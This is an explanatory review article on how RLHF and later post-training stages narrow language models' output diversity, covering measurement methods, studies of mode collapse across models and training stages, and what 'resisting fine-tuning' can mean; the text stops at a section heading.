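# RLHF, narrower outputs and resistance to further fine-tuning

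## What does RLHF do to a model, and how are variety and adaptability measured?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, using people's judgements of their answers. People compare answers and choose the better one, a second model learns to predict those choices, and the language model then learns to give answers that the second model scores highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method's origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control, as well as recent machine learning.

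Models trained with RLHF tend to give much the same answer each time they are asked the same question, and usually a conventional one. Several studies also find that these models improve less than models without RLHF when trained further on something new. The evidence for narrower answers is much stronger than the evidence for resistance to further training, and neither effect implies the other. For example, a model could have a single stock answer for each question and still be easy to retrain.

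### A model as a distribution over answers

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far, and the software draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer, so for any prompt, a model defines a probability distribution over possible answers.

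Pretraining sets the first version of that distribution. The developer adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, to make the text of a huge corpus as probable as possible. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the loss as the average of −log(probability of the actual next token). If people finish a sentence in thirty different ways, the loss is lowest when the model gives each ending a probability that matches how often people write it, because a near-zero probability on something people do write raises the loss sharply. The resulting base model continues text plausibly, but it may continue a question with five more questions instead of an answer.

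As a toy example, suppose a prompt asks for a fruit and only four answers are possible: apple, banana, cherry and mango. Before a round of training, the model assigns each a probability of 0.25. Afterwards, it assigns 0.7 to apple and 0.1 to each of the others.

Entropy, −Σ p ln p, measures how evenly the model spreads its probability across answers. It falls from 1.39 before training to 0.94 after, and would be zero if the model were certain to answer apple. The exponential of entropy is the effective number of answers, which falls from 4 to about 2.6.

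Temperature is a setting that the user or developer chooses when sampling, and it leaves the weights alone. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. At 0.5, apple goes from 0.7 to 0.94, and at 2 it drops to 0.47. (In a real model the adjustment acts on each token, not on whole answers.)

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution has moved from another. For the change from the old model to the new one, it is Σ p_new ln(p_new / p_old), which is 0.45 in the fruit example and would be zero if nothing had changed. The result depends on the order of the two models. If the new model dropped mango entirely, this version would stay finite, but the version with the models swapped would become infinite. Pretraining minimises the swapped version, with the corpus as the first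 distribution, and RLHF uses the version in the formula.

### From base model to instruct model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the RLHF pipeline that most later work follows. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used it to turn OpenAI's base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

The pipeline starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Ouyang and colleagues had a team of about 40 contractors write example answers to roughly 13,000 prompts, then trained the model to reproduce them, using the same loss as in pretraining but applied to the answers. They made sixteen passes over this data. The loss on held-out examples stopped improving after one pass, but further passes kept raising reward scores and human ratings. The people who write the examples set the range of answers the model imitates, and 13,000 prompts cover a much smaller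 range than the web does.

Next comes the reward model. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and each ranking yields a comparison for every pair, so between 6 and 36 of them. To turn comparisons into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired contests. It gives each answer a score r and sets

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

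where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). Only the gap between the scores counts. A gap of zero means an even split among raters, a gap of one means that 73% choose A, and a gap of three means 95%. The reward model is itself a language model with a single number as its output, and training minimises −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all the comparisons.

Chaudhari and colleagues object that one score per answer averages over everyone who gave feedback. If six raters in ten prefer a brisk reply and four prefer a warm one, the fitted scores differ by ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.4 in favour of brisk. The gap would be the same if all ten raters leaned slightly towards brisk, so the scores don't show whether the raters were split into two camps. Such disagreement is not rare, since the contractors who labelled data for InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

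Then the reinforcement learning proper begins. The model writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (usually proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, which limits the size of each update) shifts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard objective:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

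Here x is the prompt, y the answer, π the model in training, and π_ref a frozen reference copy, normally the model as it stood after SFT. The weight β sets the penalty for moving away from the reference, so a larger β keeps the model closer to it. (Some papers use the inverse of this weight.) *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) sets β to 0.05. At that value, the penalty for the whole shift towards apple would be about 0.02 units of reward, which is the gap between two answers that raters prefer 50.6% to 49.4%. This toy example gives a sense of how small the penalty for a change of habit can be, but divergence adds up over tokens, so the penalty for a long answer can be much larger.

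Ouyang and colleagues included the penalty to limit over-optimisation, in which the model finds answers that the reward model scores highly but people would not. Rafailov and colleagues expected a further benefit, "maintaining the generation diversity and preventing mode-collapse to single high-reward answers", though this was an expectation rather than a measured result. How far the penalty can preserve diversity depends on the objective's exact optimum, which is a reweighted copy of the reference model.

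Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, skips the reward model. They rearranged the optimum so that an answer's reward equals β times the log of π(y)/π_ref(y), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only differences between rewards, so the prompt term cancels and leaves a loss on the preference pairs themselves:

loss = −log σ( β · log[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − β · log[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)] ),

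with y_w the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. The model does not have to generate any answers during training. Since the loss depends only on the gap between the two terms, it can fall even while both answers become less probable, provided the rejected one falls faster.

*OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) as a method that replaces RLHF's learned reward model with a deterministic, rule-based verifier. The verifier might check a final answer in arithmetic or run a program against tests, so no human judges are needed.

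Recent recipes apply these methods in sequence. The most useful one for research is that of *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI released with the data and intermediate checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from every stage. Its Think branch writes out its reasoning before it answers, and its Instruct branch answers directly; both go through SFT, DPO and RLVR. A third branch, RL-Zero, goes straight from the base model to RLVR. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras note in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) that the RLVR stage has no KL penalty. The Instruct branch starts from the Think branch's SFT checkpoint, so the two are not independent experiments.

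The release also shows the limits of comparing a base model with a finished instruct model. An instruct model has been through several kinds of post-training, so the comparison can't identify which of them caused a difference. The base model also wasn't trained purely on web text, because Ettinger and colleagues deliberately added instruction data and reasoning traces to the later part of its training to prepare it for post-training.

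### Measuring variety

Kirk and colleagues measured two kinds of variety. For variety among answers to the same prompt, they drew 16 answers to each of 500 prompts, scored each set of 16 for diversity and averaged the 500 scores. For variety across prompts, they took the first answer to each prompt and scored those 500 answers as a single set. A model with one fixed, relevant reply to each prompt would score zero on the first measure but quite well on the second. A model that opened every reply with the same compliment and closed it with the same offer of help would lose points on the second measure, however much the middle varied.

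Sampling settings affect any such score. Kirk and colleagues sampled at temperature 1. Karouzos and colleagues used 0.6 and also cut off the least likely tokens, which makes any model look more uniform. Comparisons within either study are sound because each used the same settings for all its models, but the absolute scores can't be compared between the two studies.

O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, distinguish the diversity of a model's next-token predictions from the diversity of the texts it generates. These can differ. For example, a model may be nearly certain of every token except the first few, and those few can lead to quite different answers.

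For finished texts, the simplest measure counts distinct n-grams, an n-gram being a run of n consecutive tokens. Longer texts contain more distinct n-grams by chance, so both Kirk and colleagues and Karouzos and colleagues divide the count by the number that random draws from the vocabulary would yield, and average over runs of one to five tokens. This captures wording and nothing else. Take two answers to the question of how to sleep better:

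- "Go to bed at the same hour every night."
- "Keep a fixed bedtime, weekends included."

They have no word in common, so an n-gram count rates them as different as two sentences can be. The advice is identical.

Measures of meaning are designed to detect this. A sentence-embedding model converts each answer into a long list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. Researchers take the cosine of the angle between each pair of vectors (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle), average over all pairs and subtract the average from one. The two bedtime answers would score close to zero. But embeddings can also miss differences in meaning. "Go to bed at a different hour every night" recommends the opposite of the first answer, but an embedding model may well place the two close together because they share a subject and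 nearly the same words.

An inference classifier handles that case better. Given two sentences, it estimates the probability that one entails the other, contradicts it, or does neither. Karouzos and colleagues subtract the probability of contradiction from that of entailment, average over both orders and all pairs, and subtract the result from one. A score of zero means the answers all imply one another, one means they are logically unrelated, and anything above one means net contradiction. Because the classifiers train on single sentences, scores for long answers depend on how the researchers match up the sentences. A high score can come from a real range of opinions or from a model that contradicts itself at random, and Karouzos and colleagues say they cannot tell which they are seeing on contested questions.

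Kirk and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Guy Tevet and Jonathan Berant as evidence that all three measures align well with human ratings of variety. Karouzos and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that automatic measures lag behind human judgement. Both claims can be true, and together they are a reason to trust a large drop on several measures more than a small drop on one.

*The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) adapts a measure from ecology, where the exponential of entropy gives an effective number of species. The calculation starts with a table of similarities between every pair of answers, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Dividing the table by the number of answers gives a new table whose eigenvalues sum to one and show how the similarity divides among independent directions. The Vendi score is the exponential of the entropy of these eigenvalues.

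If all four answers are identical, every entry in the table is 1, or 1/4 after division. The eigenvalues are then 1, 0, 0 and 0, their entropy is zero, and the score is e^0 = 1. If the four answers are unrelated, the table has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. After division, all four eigenvalues are 1/4, their entropy is ln 4, and the score is 4. Two pairs of duplicates give eigenvalues of 1/2, 1/2, 0 and 0, and a score of 2. The score can therefore be read as the number of really different answers in the set.

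This gives the Vendi score an advantage over average dissimilarity, which flattens out as variety grows. When the number of equally common kinds of answer rises from two to four to eight, average dissimilarity rises from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.875, while the Vendi score doubles each time. However, the Vendi score is only as good as the similarity table used to calculate it. Karouzos and colleagues build their table from sentence embeddings, so their scores also have the bedtime problem.

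When answers are either right or wrong, researchers often use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Two models can each get 50% of their attempts right on a pair of questions and still differ in pass@k. A model that succeeds half the time on both questions has a pass@4 of 1 − (1/2)^4, or 94%. A model that always solves the first question and never solves the second has a pass@k of 50% for any k. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) therefore treats pass@k with k above one as a measure of diversity, and also counts the distinct final answers per question. But pass@k also rises with accuracy, and a model can lose variety just because it has stopped making mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues therefore compute diversity twice, once over all the answers and once over the correct ones.

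### What it can mean to resist fine-tuning

Variety has too many measures, whereas a single phrase about adaptability, "resists fine-tuning", covers three different findings. A test for one of these findings provides little evidence about the others.

A model may gain less from further training after RLHF. To test this, researchers train a base model and an instruct model on the same data, tune the learning rate for each, continue until scores stop rising, and compare the improvement. The comparison is harder to interpret when the two models start from different scores. If the base model goes from 30% to 60% on the new task and the instruct model goes from 55% to 65%, the instruct model gains a third as much but still finishes ahead. A study therefore needs to report both gains and final scores.

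A model may also learn more slowly but reach the same final performance. This can be tested by counting the examples or updates each model needs to reach a fixed score. If a run stops early, it is impossible to tell whether the model is learning slowly or has hit its limit. In reinforcement learning, speed depends partly on the variety of a model's own answers, because a batch of answers that all earn the same reward gives no signal about which to favor. *Olmo 3*'s developers had a similar problem and discarded prompts on which the success rate was already too high to give a useful learning signal, according to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy used to develop the models. Plasticity, the usual word for how readily a trained model improves on something new, can refer to the size of the gain or its speed, and papers do not always specify which.

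A model may also learn the new task but lose other abilities. Detecting this requires testing the model before and after on tasks that weren't part of the new training. InstructGPT is an early example. During RLHF, its scores fell below GPT-3's on some public language benchmarks, even as raters came to prefer its answers. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced the losses by mixing in updates on pretraining text. The model's weights changed readily, and some of those changes damaged skills that nobody was trying to change, so a high rate of forgetting isn't evidence that a model is hard to train.

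## How much narrower do the outputs become?

The loss of variety ranges from slight to severe, depending on the task and the comparison model. Only a few studies compare a model just before and after the preference stage. Most compare a base model with a finished instruct model, or measure only instruct models.

### Summaries and instructions

Kirk and colleagues ran the first controlled comparison. They trained LLaMA 7B, a base model from Meta with seven billion weights, to summarise Reddit posts. They used about 120,000 posts with summaries for SFT and about 64,000 human comparisons to train the reward model. They then applied RLHF to the SFT model, so any difference between the two models comes from the RLHF stage.

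When each model summarised the same post 16 times, the RLHF model's summaries varied much less, both in wording and in meaning as measured by embeddings. The inference classifier showed no meaningful difference, perhaps because faithful summaries of one post rarely contradict each other. The gap was much smaller when Kirk and colleagues compared summaries of different posts. They found similar trends in several sizes of OPT, an older family of Meta models.

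They also tested best-of-16 sampling, in which the SFT model writes 16 summaries and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. This selects for high reward without changing any weights. Across different posts, the chosen summaries were at least about as varied as ordinary SFT summaries in wording and embeddings. Selecting for high reward therefore can't fully explain why the RLHF model's summaries of different posts resemble one another. Kirk and colleagues took that resemblance, though small, as evidence of the "mode collapse" that a 2022 online post had described, in which a model keeps to one style whatever the prompt.

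Kirk and colleagues' evidence for lost variety comes only from summarisation. For instruction following, they ran initial diversity tests on models from AlpacaFarm, a project that had trained SFT and RLHF models on the same LLaMA base, and found no meaningful differences. They suspect the measures are at fault, since these suit outputs of about a sentence, and they note that RLHF models write longer answers, which complicates the comparison.

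RLHF did improve the answers, as judged by GPT-4. The RLHF models beat the SFT models on both tasks, including on kinds of input absent from training. In summarisation, both models lost about the same amount of quality when given news articles, which were new to them. In instruction following, the RLHF model's advantage grew much larger on the hardest test, which used requests with several dependent steps, but by only about 3.5 percentage points on an easier set of unfamiliar instructions.

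Kirk and colleagues then raised β, the weight of the KL penalty, to see whether they could trade some of this quality for variety. Quality fell, as they expected, but so did the variety of answers to the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues had instead expected the penalty to preserve that variety.

*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that the entropy of answers declines continuously during RLHF, and calls the loss of diversity a critical limit on how far the method can scale. Measuring entropy throughout training avoids a problem with comparing finished models, which may differ in unrelated ways.

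### Random numbers, games and confidence

Random numbers make a clean test because the right distribution is known exactly. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared Meta's Llama 3.1 base model with four post-trained versions, at 8 billion and 70 billion weights. Three versions come from Tülu 3, an openly published training recipe, and were taken after SFT, after DPO, and after the final reinforcement learning stage. The fourth is Llama-Instruct, Meta's release.

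West and Potts asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 valid answers. The base models came fairly close to an even spread. Every post-trained model favoured 7, which is also a common human choice, and Llama-Instruct gave it most of the time. The post-trained models' chi-squared divergence, a standard measure of distance from an even spread, was roughly ten or more times that of the base models. 7 was also the base models' most frequent answer, so post-training strengthened an existing bias. The 70B models were further from an even spread than the 8B ones.

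Asking for ten numbers at once evened out the overall counts, and at 70B all three Tülu versions came closer to an even spread than the base model did. But the post-trained models did this by avoiding repeats, which can't be seen from the counts alone. Ten fair draws from eleven numbers contain about three repeats on average, and only about one sequence in 650 has none. The base models most often produced three repeats, while every post-trained model most often produced none.

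Predictable players are easier to beat in games such as rock-paper-scissors. West and Potts had each model play 500 ten-round games against a program that had access to the model's probabilities for its next move and played whatever beat the most likely one. They also tested hide-and-seek, in which the program searched the model's most likely hiding place. The scores below are for the 70B models and show the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

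| Player | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide-and-seek |
|---|---:|---:|
| Perfectly random player | 0.0 | 71.4 |
| Base model | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tülu after SFT | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tülu after DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu, full recipe | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −50.1 | −38.0 |

In hide-and-seek, the base model won about three-quarters of its rounds, while Llama-Instruct won fewer than a third. SFT accounted for about 45 points of the Tülu decline and DPO for another 36, while the final reinforcement learning stage added little. In rock-paper-scissors, DPO hurt performance more than SFT did. The post-trained models were also more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, a pattern the base models did not consistently show.

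The same sharpening can distort a model's confidence in factual answers. A model is calibrated if the answers it gives a probability of 70% are right about 70% of the time. Base models are often well calibrated, but Chaudhari and colleagues warn that RLHF models may lose this calibration because their probabilities are skewed towards the likelier answers. OpenAI reported such a loss for GPT-4. Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 60% and another 40%, and each is right that often. If training sharpens the split to 90 to 10, the favoured answer is still right 60% of the time, so an accuracy score that checks only the top answer won't change, but anyone who relies on the model's probabilities will trust that answer too much.

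### Open-ended questions

For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,070 real questions with no single right answer from a log of chatbot conversations. They put 100 of them to more than 70 models, 50 times each. For 79% of model-question pairs, the average cosine similarity between the sentence embeddings of the model's answers was above 0.8.

Different companies' models also gave similar answers. The average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and was 0.81 for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o. Asked to describe a line of phone cases, both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen returned the same nine-word motto for a self-help page. If models agree this closely, a user who consults several of them gets fewer independent ideas than the number of models suggests.

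Much of a raw similarity score of 0.8 reflects only that the answers are on the same topic. Jiang and colleagues give a reference point of 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired answers, but they acknowledge that this is not a matched baseline, since those pairs mostly answer different questions. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) uses the same data to build a stricter baseline from pairs of answers that address the same question but express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Among all same-question pairs, 61% exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to add variety. That is two to three times the stricter baseline, so a shared topic does not fully explain the similarity.

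Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the best-known example, in which Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time and saw two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. In responses from 43 of the original study's models, Schaeffer and colleagues found a river in 90% and weaving in only 3%. In fresh responses from 15 newer models, the river's share was 80.5%. Among the newer responses that gave a single metaphor, the effective number of comparisons was 1.86. The answers did have little variety, but they formed one main cluster rather than two. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, so it is a poor guide to the others.

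People might also compare time to a river, since the metaphor is one of the oldest. Neither study has human answers to compare. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some from crowdworkers, but they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions and did not use the answers as a baseline.

In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) counted two answers as different only if someone who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other, instead of using a similarity threshold. A story with the same plot and new character names doesn't count as different. They labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by this rule and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. It matched the human labels on 79 of the remaining 100. They then sampled ten answers to each of 1,100 prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.76 different answers per prompt, and GPT-4o averaged 2.88.

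Smaller models generally gave more distinct answers. The count for Google's Gemma 2 fell from 5.66 at 2 billion weights to 3.25 at 9 billion and 3.03 at 27 billion. The Llama models mostly followed the same pattern, though the 405B model gave more distinct answers (3.20) than the 70B model (2.49). Some of the small models' variety came from poor answers. Llama 3.2 1B had the highest count, 6.74, but on a ten-point score that also rewards quality it got 2.81, below GPT-4o's 3.27. Gemma 2 2B had the highest score on that measure, 4.63, so poor answers don't explain the whole difference.

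Eight of the researchers answered 100 of the prompts themselves. Although they all worked or studied at one institution, their answers were more varied than those of most models. But this compares eight people with one model sampled eight times, and one person asked the same question eight times would probably repeat themselves too. Whether repetition is a fault also depends on the question. GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five answers that Zhang and colleagues print for "What's the best car to get in 2023?". One buyer might welcome the consistency, but if millions of buyers ask, they all get the same recommendation.

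Neither *Artificial Hivemind* nor *NoveltyBench* compares a model before and after RLHF. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) asked two open model families Jiang and colleagues' 100 questions and found that the answers were already very similar after SFT. This is a reason not to attribute all of the similarity to preference training.

### Simulated people and invented customers

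Some social scientists have proposed using language models in place of human participants. For that purpose, the source of variety in the answers matters as much as the amount. A hundred simulated people could give varied answers because each one answers at random, or because they differ in stable ways, as real people do. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, tried to separate these two sources by comparing the variation within each simulated individual with the variation across the population.

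One study tested models in two areas with plentiful human data, one of them the colours that people associate with words. No model reached human-like diversity. Models trained on human or AI preferences generally showed less diversity than versions with only instruction tuning. This comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of preference training than a comparison with base models would.

An earlier study, *Creativity Has Left the Chat* (Mohammadi, 2024), had the base and chat versions of Meta's Llama-2-7B each invent 100 customers, one at a time, with names, ages, nationalities and personality types. Each customer then reviewed an imaginary coffee machine that connects to a smartwatch. The chat model's customers and reviews were more repetitive than the base model's, which would make the chat model less useful to a marketing team that wants to test a product on a range of imagined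 buyers.

Mohammadi also had both models continue the words "Grace Hopper was" 200 times. The chat model's continuations formed tight clusters, and when Mohammadi pushed the text off course, the model returned to its usual version. This narrowness is stronger than a preference for certain first words, because the rest of the answer stays narrow even when the opening changes. These experiments are now mainly of historical interest. They cover one pair of small models from 2023, and the chat model had been through SFT as well as RLHF.

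### Current models

The broadest measurement of current models is *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026), which asked 105 models, including GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, for one-word answers to 96 prompts such as "Name a tree". Parikh gave each model every prompt eight times between July and early October 2026. Parikh counted exact matches, so the results don't depend on embeddings or on another model's judgement.

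Oak made up 95% of the trees the models named, hammer 95% of the tools and rose 92% of the flowers. A single answer made up at least 80% of the total in 28 of the 96 categories, and in the median category the top answer made up 58%. When asked simply to pick a word, the models said "serendipity" 46% of the time. Oak still came first in 95% of the free-form replies, so the one-word limit didn't create the effect. The limit did change the answers for names, as the models usually chose Picasso as the painter when they had one word and Vincent van Gogh when they had more.

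This study does have a human comparison. Psychologists had earlier recorded what people say first when asked to list members of a category, and 20 of those categories match Parikh's. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20. When asked to list trees, only 31% of people said oak first. On average across categories, the most common answer made up 69% of model responses and 36% of human ones.

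The comparison isn't a matched experiment, because the people were listing as many examples as they could. They were also American undergraduates from around 2004, and a broader group would probably have varied more. Each model answered eight times and each person once, which could also have distorted the results, so Parikh checked them with one vote per model. In the 14 categories with full human data, the effective number of answers was then 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people.

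Some models give much more conventional answers than others. Parikh scored each model by how surprising its answers are given the other models' answers, measured in bits, where each extra bit means the answers are half as likely. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most conventional at 1.00, and Microsoft's Phi-4 was the least at 5.30. Lightly post-trained models and those tuned to play personas tended to score high, while the major labs' heavily post-trained assistants tended to score low. Of two DeepSeek models that share a pretraining run, the earlier release scored 1.61 and the later one scored 3.23. Post-training can therefore widen a model's answers as well as narrow them.

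Part of the sameness comes from how companies run their models. Many current models can reason before they answer, and Parikh tested 25 of them with reasoning on, as companies serve them, and with it off. Surprise averaged 1.54 bits with reasoning on and 2.10 with it off, and 22 of the 25 models were more conventional with it on. Users or developers can sometimes change this setting without retraining the model.

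It is less clear whether the problem is getting worse. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026 and found that different companies' models had grown more alike. The average embedding distance between models fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 on a standard creativity test, in which models list unusual uses for everyday objects, but only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32 on Jiang and colleagues' questions. Patel and colleagues collected only one answer per prompt from each model, so they did not measure how often a single model repeats itself.

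Parikh's data show a more uneven pattern. Successive GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen releases became more conventional, but some of Anthropic's generation-5 Claude models became less so. Once Parikh separated small models from flagships, there was no clear trend across the six major providers. The two studies use different tasks and measures, so they don't contradict each other outright. Together, though, they are weaker evidence of a steady trend towards uniformity than Patel and colleagues' result is alone.

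*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) covers 23 models and 13 languages and reports that the effect is generally present across them, not only in English. The size of the effect depended far more on how well a model handles a language than on features of the language, such as word structure.

### Are the answers mundane?

Many readers find chatbot writing dull and repetitive. *Generative AI mode collapse*, an essay on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, mentions "AI slop", "ChatGPTese", and models that refuse to write poetry that doesn't rhyme. Researchers have measured repetition far more thoroughly than dullness, and either can occur without the other.

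Word frequency alone does not explain the models' shared favourites. "Serendipity", for example, is a strange word to call mundane, and it ranks 113th by frequency in ordinary text among the 122 words that Parikh's models produced for that prompt. More broadly, if models picked among their answers in proportion to how common the words are, the top answer would average 12% of the total, but it averages 63%. The favourites are often the textbook example of a category, and the models rarely give people's second choices. Orange was the first fruit named by 14% of people, but it came up in only 3 of 828 model answers.

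Poetry provides some direct evidence about blandness. West and Potts had the 70B base model, Llama-Instruct and the full Tülu model write four-line poems about coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones. Human judges compared the poems in pairs, judging originality, pleasantness and overall preference separately. The base model won on originality for all four topics but never on pleasantness. Its winning coffee poem begins "Adenosine wrapped in caffeine, original", while a Tülu poem about coffee begins "Rich aroma fills the air".

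The judges' overall preferences barely correlated with originality (−0.08) and correlated modestly with pleasantness (0.34). If people who supply preference data have similar tastes, training on their choices would reward pleasant poems over surprising ones. This is a plausible explanation for bland writing, but the contest was small, with five poems per model on each topic. The judges recognised the base model's poems as original but didn't much like them. Their median place in overall preference was between tenth and eleventh out of fifteen.

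The evidence on safe plots and stock phrasing mostly compares finished models with people. Patel and colleagues cite work in which models' short stories scored below human ones on novelty, surprise and diversity, and other work finding that models reuse plot elements. Parikh cites a study by Gueorguieva and colleagues in which six models shared one template for expressing empathy. These findings support the complaint that chatbots write to a formula, but they can't show that RLHF caused this. The best evidence that it did is still the resemblance Kirk and colleagues found between summaries of different posts, and that effect was small.

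The sameness can carry over into what people write with a model's help. Patel and colleagues describe an experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser in which some writers received story ideas from a model. Readers judged these writers' stories more creative and better written than those of unaided writers, but the stories were also more alike. Parikh cites work on co-written essays by Vishakh Padmakumar and He He, who traced the loss of variety to the use of an aligned model. A teacher may find nothing wrong with one such essay and notice the sameness only after reading thirty.

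## Which training stage narrows outputs, and how much of the loss is wrong answers?

Researchers first blamed RLHF for narrow outputs because of text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions without using RLHF. In November 2022, a researcher writing as Janus at Conjecture, an AI safety company, described the model in a post titled "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF". When asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 almost always replied that there is no one answer to the question, and it often gave a single next token more than 99% of the probability. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97. The base model, davinci, gave varied replies about bugs and spread its numbers fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42.

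Janus tried to undo the effect by raising the temperature. At 1.4 the replies barely changed. At 1.9 they soon turned into nonsense, but they stayed close to the stock answer until the first nonsensical word, so training had done something more complicated than lowering the temperature. Janus also rewrote the opening of a reply and let the model continue. The continuation usually reached the same conclusion as before, that it is up to the individual to decide whether bugs are real.

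Janus then learned that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002, added a correction and shortened the title to *Mysteries of mode collapse*. Commenters on *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post about the error, found in OpenAI's documentation that the model had been trained by SFT on answers written by people and on model outputs that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. Jan Leike of OpenAI told one commenter that those outputs came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few, if any, from base models. If some of the earlier models had been through RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have picked up their narrowness by imitating them.

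A later post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, tried the same kind of prompt on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. This model did not strongly favor 97. Across four random-number prompts, the base model's entropy was not consistently higher than that of the SFT or RLHF model. The post suggests as a reason that RLHF includes a KL penalty, which ordinary SFT lacks. But four prompts are weak evidence, and OpenAI's interface did not show every token's probability. The post also acknowledges a counterexample, GPT-4's loss of calibration, in which RLHF did lower entropy.

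One commenter objected that entropy per token is the wrong thing to measure, citing a story that Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, had told Janus. Christiano's team had accidentally over-trained a GPT model on a reward for positive sentiment, and its text ended up at a wedding party whatever the prompt. Such a model could vary its wording a lot and still always end at the wedding, so its token entropy might look normal. The same commenter found text-davinci-003's poems far more uniform than text-davinci-002's, the opposite of the result with random numbers.

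### One stage at a time

In *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, O'Mahony and colleagues fine-tuned a series of models in a controlled setup and measured the diversity of next-token predictions and of finished texts after each step. SFT and the reward-based step affected the two kinds of diversity differently. A study of token probabilities can therefore reach a different conclusion from a study of finished texts, even when both are right.

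Other studies have attributed the loss of diversity to different stages, depending on the task. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (2025) found that during SFT on reasoning problems, models got better at solving them on the first try but pass@k fell rapidly, and later reinforcement learning did not restore it. Karouzos and colleagues report that a 2025 study of story writing by Max Peeperkorn and others found the steepest drop in diversity at DPO. Kirk and colleagues' summarisation experiment had already shown that RLHF can remove variety that remains after SFT.

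The stage that narrows outputs most can differ even within one model family. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measures narrowing by the branching factor, which is the exponential of the average entropy per token and can be read as the number of plausible next tokens at each step. In the 7-billion-weight version of Olmo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, SFT cut the branching factor by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13-billion version, SFT cut it by 14.9% and DPO by 25.6%.

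*I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) measured diversity in the 7-billion-parameter version differently, by how surprising each further answer is given the earlier ones. Diversity fell at each stage (SFT, DPO and RLVR) on both sets of prompts. The predictions were registered in advance, which makes this better evidence than most that each stage contributes something. We still can't tell from this how much each stage would contribute if the order were different.

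The order of the training stages matters because each stage starts from the model the previous one produced. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), which studies models' values rather than the variety of their outputs, accounts for this by training each model along five paths: SFT alone, SFT then DPO, SFT then a form of reinforcement learning, and SFT then both in either order. Researchers who study released checkpoints are limited to the order the developer chose.

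### Three branches of Olmo 3

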